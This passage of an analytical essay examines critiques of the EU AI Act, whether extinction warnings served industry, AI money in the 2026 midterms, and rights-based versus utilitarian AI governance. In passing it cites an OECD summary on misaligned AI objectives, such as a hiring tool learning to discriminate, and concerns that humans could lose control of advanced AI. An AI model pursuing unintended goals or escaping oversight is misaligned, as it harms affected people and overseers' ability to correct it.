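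Leufer and his colleagues were angrier about other parts of the law. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023), a post of 14 December 2023, has no byline, but Leufer's Access Now author page lists it among his publications. The writers describe the Act as a concession to industry and law enforcement from its earliest days. They do not discuss general-purpose models. Their complaints are about uses:

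- The Parliament had voted to ban emotion recognition in workplaces, education, policing and migration, but under pressure from member states the negotiators kept the ban only for workplaces and education, and apparently with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.
- The ban on remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, had three exceptions. The writers thought that this turned the ban into a "guidebook" for using a technology that no democracy should accept.
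- Industry and governments had successfully lobbied for a "filter" that lets developers exempt themselves from the duties on high-risk systems.

When the Parliament adopted the Act three months later, Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) quoted Leufer by name. He said EU officials had "set the lowest bar possible" in a law "littered with concessions to industry lobbying". He also condemned its exemptions for police and migration authorities. This press release does not mention general-purpose models either.

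Leufer explained the filter in *The EU AI Act Part 1*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot that he recorded with his colleague Caterina Rodelli in February 2024. Under the original proposal, a system was high-risk if its use appeared on the Act's list. The new text adds four criteria that let a developer decide its listed system poses no real risk and skip almost all the requirements. The developer has to record this decision in a public database, so campaigners would have to track down every company that had exempted itself. Leufer had thought the amendment too much of a joke to pass. The Parliament's own lawyers advised against it in a leaked opinion, but legislators kept it.

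The filter was probably a later form of the exemption Leufer had discussed with TIME. It gives developers more leeway than OpenAI had requested. OpenAI wanted legislators to shorten the list of high-risk uses, whereas the final Act lets each developer decide whether its own system belongs on the list.

Leufer gives the warnings of 2023 little part in his explanation of how this happened. He blames industry lobbying, institutional inertia and a style of compromise in which progressive legislators accepted bad provisions to get good ones. He also thinks that years of hostile opinion pieces about the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data-protection law, had destroyed the Commission's confidence. All this could have weakened the Act even if nobody had mentioned extinction. His account therefore strongly supports the claim that companies resist binding duties, but gives no support to the claim that they needed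 talk of extinction to do so.

### Were the warnings a strategy?

Writing for AlgorithmWatch in April 2026, Nicolas Kayser-Bril compares AI executives with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research and casting doubt on the existing evidence. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a larger future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers can control their creations. He notes that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused, and recalls that Elon Musk once promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a Californian high-speed railway. He does not allege a plot, but thinks executives probably saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it.

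Leufer's best evidence is the speech in which Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement. Seconds later, she praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed, as we would expect if the claim about steering were right. But three months after the speech, EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for AI model makers.

Kayser-Bril's other points are weaker. The pause letter asked all laboratories to stop together, and an executive might sincerely want that but refuse to stop alone and let competitors get ahead. He also says that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally suggest that some of the companies believe their own warnings.

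In April 2023, members of the European Parliament cited the pause letter when they called for stricter law on powerful general-purpose models, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the letter, had been asking for such rules for almost a year. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) proposed much heavier requirements than any in the final Act: makers would have to register their models, assess foreseeable misuse and submit to an outside conformity assessment before sale.

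The institute's arguments in that paper were about present harms. It cited a model with an anti-Muslim bias, models that revealed personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told someone to commit suicide. It was also concerned about small companies that build on such models, a concern that also appears in the brief Leufer later signed.

The Future of Life Institute was also behind the October 2022 letter, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). It and Access Now were therefore jointly asking for duties on AI makers a month after OpenAI had asked officials to limit them. In July 2023, during the final negotiations, Brakel and Uuk told legislators in *FLI Position Paper* (2023) that the recent warnings "further underline the need for a strong AI Act".

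It is therefore hard to argue that the warnings as a whole were an industry tactic. Many signatories were academics, such as Yoshua Bengio, with no company to protect. A company can still exploit a sincere warning, but to show that one did, a critic would need something like the white paper from after March 2023, in which a company cites extinction as a reason to relax the rules on its current products.

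Critics have a better case on the detailed rules. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, and a Code of Practice explains how makers can comply with them. In 2025, more than 15 organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned the Commission that the third draft risked neglecting fundamental rights and children's safety, according to 5Rights Foundation's *the EU's Code of Practice for General Purpose AI cannot abandon children*. Such neglect would be consistent with a shift of attention towards catastrophic risks, but also with companies' reluctance to take on more duties.

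### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer a test outside Europe, because donors had to choose sides. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

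Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. More than $8 million of that was spent opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic congressional primary. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. A good deal of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races was therefore spent in favour of regulation.

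Brockman's donations fit the industry-interest argument fairly well. OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed the extinction statement, and three years later Brockman, its president, was using his own money to fund a campaign against regulation. Many of OpenAI's employees objected, and he withdrew a further $25 million. Andreessen's donations fit the argument badly, because he spent as much as anyone to prevent regulation and had ridiculed the fear of extinction. Anthropic is the clearest exception, since its leaders issue the warnings and fund campaigns for stricter rules. A critic could reply that a rich company can bear rules that would burden smaller competitors, and the election figures are consistent with that.

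The campaign also gives some reason to doubt that frightening people is good advertising. Leading the Future spent little in contested races in the autumn, and the Republican in South Carolina on whom it spent $4.8 million, its largest outlay in a competitive general election, lost. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centres and systems that promise to "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Election results cannot show whether investors and business customers take the same warnings as a sign of a valuable product.

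## Human rights, effective altruism and the later record, 2024–2026

Leufer gave warnings of extinction only a small role when he explained how the AI Act was weakened. He gave them a larger one in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, which Access Now posted on 24 September 2024, six months after the Parliament adopted the law. The post discusses threats to rights-based governance, meaning regulation that starts from enforceable human rights and bans uses that cannot respect them. It has no byline, and colleagues may have helped write it, but Access Now lists it on Leufer's author page, so it is fair to treat it as his.

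Most of the post concerns other threats. Leufer complains that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI are full of exemptions, and that two UN General Assembly resolutions cover only the non-military domain. He writes that Israel signed the treaty while using AI to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. He also blames industry lobbying. He then turns to the growing influence of people and organisations aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation and has funded much work on existential risk.

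Leufer writes that some fringe organisations have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies, but names none. He thinks even the moderate ones take "a radically utilitarian approach to AI governance". Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best total outcome for everyone. Leufer considers this approach fundamentally at odds with human rights and adds that it distracts from real harms, which is the displacement argument again. His objection to utilitarianism would hold even if the public had unlimited attention, so survey experiments can't refute it.

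Leufer gives no figures for the movement's influence, but AlgorithmWatch's later position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), gives some. It reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy put $336 million into AI safety research. A fellowship the foundation funded also placed an adviser in 2022 with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of money and access, but it doesn't show what the adviser changed.

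### Totals and limits

Suppose a government wants to put face recognition in every public place in the European Union and keep a record of where everyone goes. It argues that the cameras might catch someone using AI to build a weapon that could kill everybody. Assume, for illustration, that the cameras lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million.

About eight billion people are alive, so the expected gain is 8,000 lives. Many people would think that too little to justify constantly watching some 450 million residents. But an advocate who also counts future generations might assume that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives, which raises the expected gain to 100 million lives. Even if the cameras lowered the risk by only one in a billion, the gain would still be 100,000 lives. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of future people, which nobody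 can check, and a large enough number will justify nearly anything.

Loi and colleagues argue more generally that multiplying even a small probability by virtually endless generations gives a result that outweighs any harm affecting only living people. They add that the probabilities have weak support. You can learn a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but estimates of when human-level AI will arrive come from polling experts about something that has never happened.

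The example is plausible. AI Myths discussed Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) Bostrom considered whether near-total surveillance might be needed if a cheap technology could destroy civilisation. He also warned that such surveillance would itself be dangerous.

Leufer's approach starts with the people under surveillance. He wants the UN to define which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and to take steps to prohibit them. This would prevent a government from reopening the question by citing a larger estimate of the benefits.

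Human-rights law does sometimes weigh one thing against another, though. The ban on torture is absolute, but a state may limit privacy if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. This test supports a ban on mass biometric surveillance only if tracking everybody without suspicion can never be proportionate. That is a reasonable position, partly because a state must show that a measure works and that nothing milder would do, which it could hardly show for a one-in-a-million effect. But it is a judgement about a whole class of cases, and someone who accepts human rights could still dispute it.

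The conflict is less sharp than Leufer suggests, for two reasons. A utilitarian might also reject the cameras, because a government that can follow everyone is hard to remove, and under a permanent tyranny humanity would lose control of its future. And many defenders of rights would allow an exception in an extreme case. If a week of face recognition were certain to stop a plague that would kill billions, few people would insist on taking the cameras down. Anyone who allows that exception has to consider how likely the catastrophe is, though rights can still keep small and speculative probabilities from determining policy.

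### The right to life

An obvious reply to Leufer is that extinction would violate everyone's right to life at once. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects that right, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in General Comment 36 (2018) that states must address reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The committee applied this duty to nuclear weapons and climate change. It did not discuss human extinction by AI, but a government that took that danger seriously could cite the same duty.

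This reply gives less than some people who worry about extinction would want. The duty protects people, and it is at least unclear that it protects the trillions who might exist one day. It must also be met while respecting all other rights, so it would support testing dangerous models much more readily than putting a camera on every street. The reply does show that human rights and concern about extinction are compatible. The remaining dispute is whether the threat is foreseeable, which is a question about AI rather than ethics.

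People can also worry about existential risk without being utilitarians. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that we also have reason to protect humanity's future out of duty to past generations and as a matter of prudence. Loi and colleagues criticise the movement severely, but they separate its calculations from the claim that future people matter, which they accept. They suggest that human rights abuses may themselves lead to catastrophe by eroding democracy and leaving governments unable to cooperate against larger threats. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how far the people they criticise neglect such routes.

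Leufer's own alliances also fit badly with his description. He writes that the new advocacy organisations often have the word "future" in their names. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, which Loi and colleagues name among the influential ones. Yet it had joined Access Now in asking for duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, citing present harms as the reason. Some of its members may well reason as utilitarians, but in Brussels the institute was asking for much the same law as Leufer.

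His argument is stronger when the two ways of thinking give different answers. An organisation that cares only about total welfare will support a ban on face recognition if it calculates that the ban increases welfare, but may withdraw its support if that calculation changes. Rights campaigners therefore cannot rely on such an organisation, even if it has been a useful ally so far.

### From "cannot refute" to "never"

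Near the end of his list of threats, Leufer writes that regulators are losing energy to fear-mongering over "science fiction risks that will never materialize", while people ignore surveillance, the distortion of information, and the use of AI to abuse women and children. His claim that these risks will never materialize is the strongest statement about existential risk in any text linked to him. His own project, AI Myths, acknowledged in 2020 that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence. In 2023, Access Now said only that the models of the day were not a danger, and it signed a letter that called existential risks "remote".

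Leufer gives no argument for the large step from "remote" to impossible. A few paragraphs earlier he calls the same kind of risk "speculative", which implies that nobody knows. He has also just named "existential" risk as the concern of the organisations he is criticising. He may mean only the wilder scenarios, but he doesn't say which of their worries he would exempt.

The technology does not explain the change, since models were far more capable in 2024 than in 2020. Politics probably explains it better. AI Myths was a website for educating the public, whereas in the post Leufer was trying to win back an agenda he thought he was losing. He did not need the word. If rights limit what a government may do, they apply whether the chance of extinction is zero or one in a hundred. Using the word also committed him to a prediction, which was easier for his critics to attack than his principle.

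### The OECD expert group

Leufer also belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which takes a more cautious view. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, set up the group in 2023 to advise governments on where AI might lead. In the group's founding note, the OECD (2023) reported "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for artificial general intelligence and reduce its risks well before it is developed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, is one of the group's three chairs.

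The members disagreed about general intelligence at their June 2024 meeting, according to the OECD's summary (OECD, 2024). Several wanted a separate line of work on it, including the danger that humans would struggle to keep control of it. Several others thought the subject already got too much attention from people predicting doom or utopia. One participant said that big technology companies often drive such discussions to help raise money, and another proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve greatly but the familiar faults remain. Some of these remarks resemble Leufer's views, but the group's rules forbid attributing remarks, so outsiders cannot tell what he said or whether he was there.

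In November 2024, seven weeks after Leufer's post, participants asked for a way to handle internal disagreements and show them in publications. The OECD (2025) noted that one expert suggested reporting the range of opinion instead of seeking consensus.

By then the group had narrowed 38 possible risks down to ten. *AI's potential futures*, an OECD summary of the resulting report, lists invasive surveillance, excessive concentration of power, and misaligned objectives, where an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. Its example of misalignment is a hiring tool that learns from past decisions to discriminate. The summary warns that the same fault could have catastrophic consequences as systems become more autonomous. On this view, a present harm and a possible catastrophe can have the same cause. The ten recommended policies include both a ban on uses that severely infringe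 human rights, which is close to Leufer's central demand, and more money for safety research.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four broad possibilities for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a later OECD working paper whose scenarios the group reviewed. Progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and one variant of the last is superintelligence. Using evidence up to October 2025, they conclude that none of the four can be ruled out by 2030. They assign no probabilities, and some of the experts they consulted doubted that AI would match human abilities even over several decades.

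Membership does not commit Leufer to any of this, and a very capable AI would not necessarily be dangerous. Still, the working paper undermines the first step in the argument for "never", because if a panel that includes skeptics cannot rule out superintelligence within four years, nobody can be certain what would follow from it.

### Work since 2024

Leufer seems not to have commented publicly on existential risk in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether he would repeat the claim. He and Access Now continued to work on other issues.

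France held the next big summit on AI in Paris in February 2025. Access Now called it a missed opportunity in *AI Action Summit*, a statement that does not appear on Leufer's author page. The organisation welcomed a new fund for public-interest AI, but objected that few civil-society groups had been invited, that technology companies had dominated the platform, and that governments cared mainly about rapid innovation. It had made nearly the same complaint about Bletchley, where the British government's theme was catastrophe. Campaigners remained on the margins in Paris even though the theme had changed to growth, which suggests that fear of extinction was not the main reason they were excluded.

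In February 2026, Leufer's author page listed "Artificial Insecurity", a series of three posts on poor security in advanced AI tools. The posts cover how language models can expose people's data, threaten the integrity of information, and affect whether systems stay available. People worried about catastrophe also study these weaknesses in powerful general-purpose models, but Leufer focuses on the users.

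The same month he returned to the "filter" in the AI Act. Article 49(2) requires a developer that exempts its own system to register the decision. The Commission proposed deleting this requirement in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. In a joint letter of 10 February, also on his page, Access Now and its co-signatories urged legislators to keep the requirement, arguing that it prevents companies from getting around the law's core obligations. Without it, campaigners would have no register of companies that had exempted themselves.

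On 15 June 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 organisations and individuals called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They warned that AI was becoming a way to rubber-stamp killing at unprecedented speed and scale. Access Now lists the statement under Leufer's name. It shows that he is willing to demand a halt when lives are at stake, though unlike the 2023 pause letter, it concerns a use of AI that is already killing people.

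Others now speak for Access Now on AI. Franco Giandana Gigena, a policy analyst, delivered its contribution to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. At the dialogue, Access Now asked for human-rights safeguards and for the views of poorer countries to count alongside those of the leading AI powers.

### The alarm of September 2026

Extinction had meanwhile become a popular subject. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Loi and colleagues' objection applies to these figures, which are personal judgements and not measurements, but it applies equally to "never", which amounts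 to a judgement of 0%.

In his 2024 post, Leufer wrote that the focus on speculative risks was one of the things that suit companies hoping to avoid strong regulation. Coxon's warning did not suit them, because he used the danger to accuse the companies. Axios reported that lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people were now asking why anyone was racing towards a technology that its own builders believed could destroy humanity. A company hoping to avoid regulation would hardly want legislators to ask that question, although public alarm doesn't show that the danger is real and may fade before any legislature acts on it.
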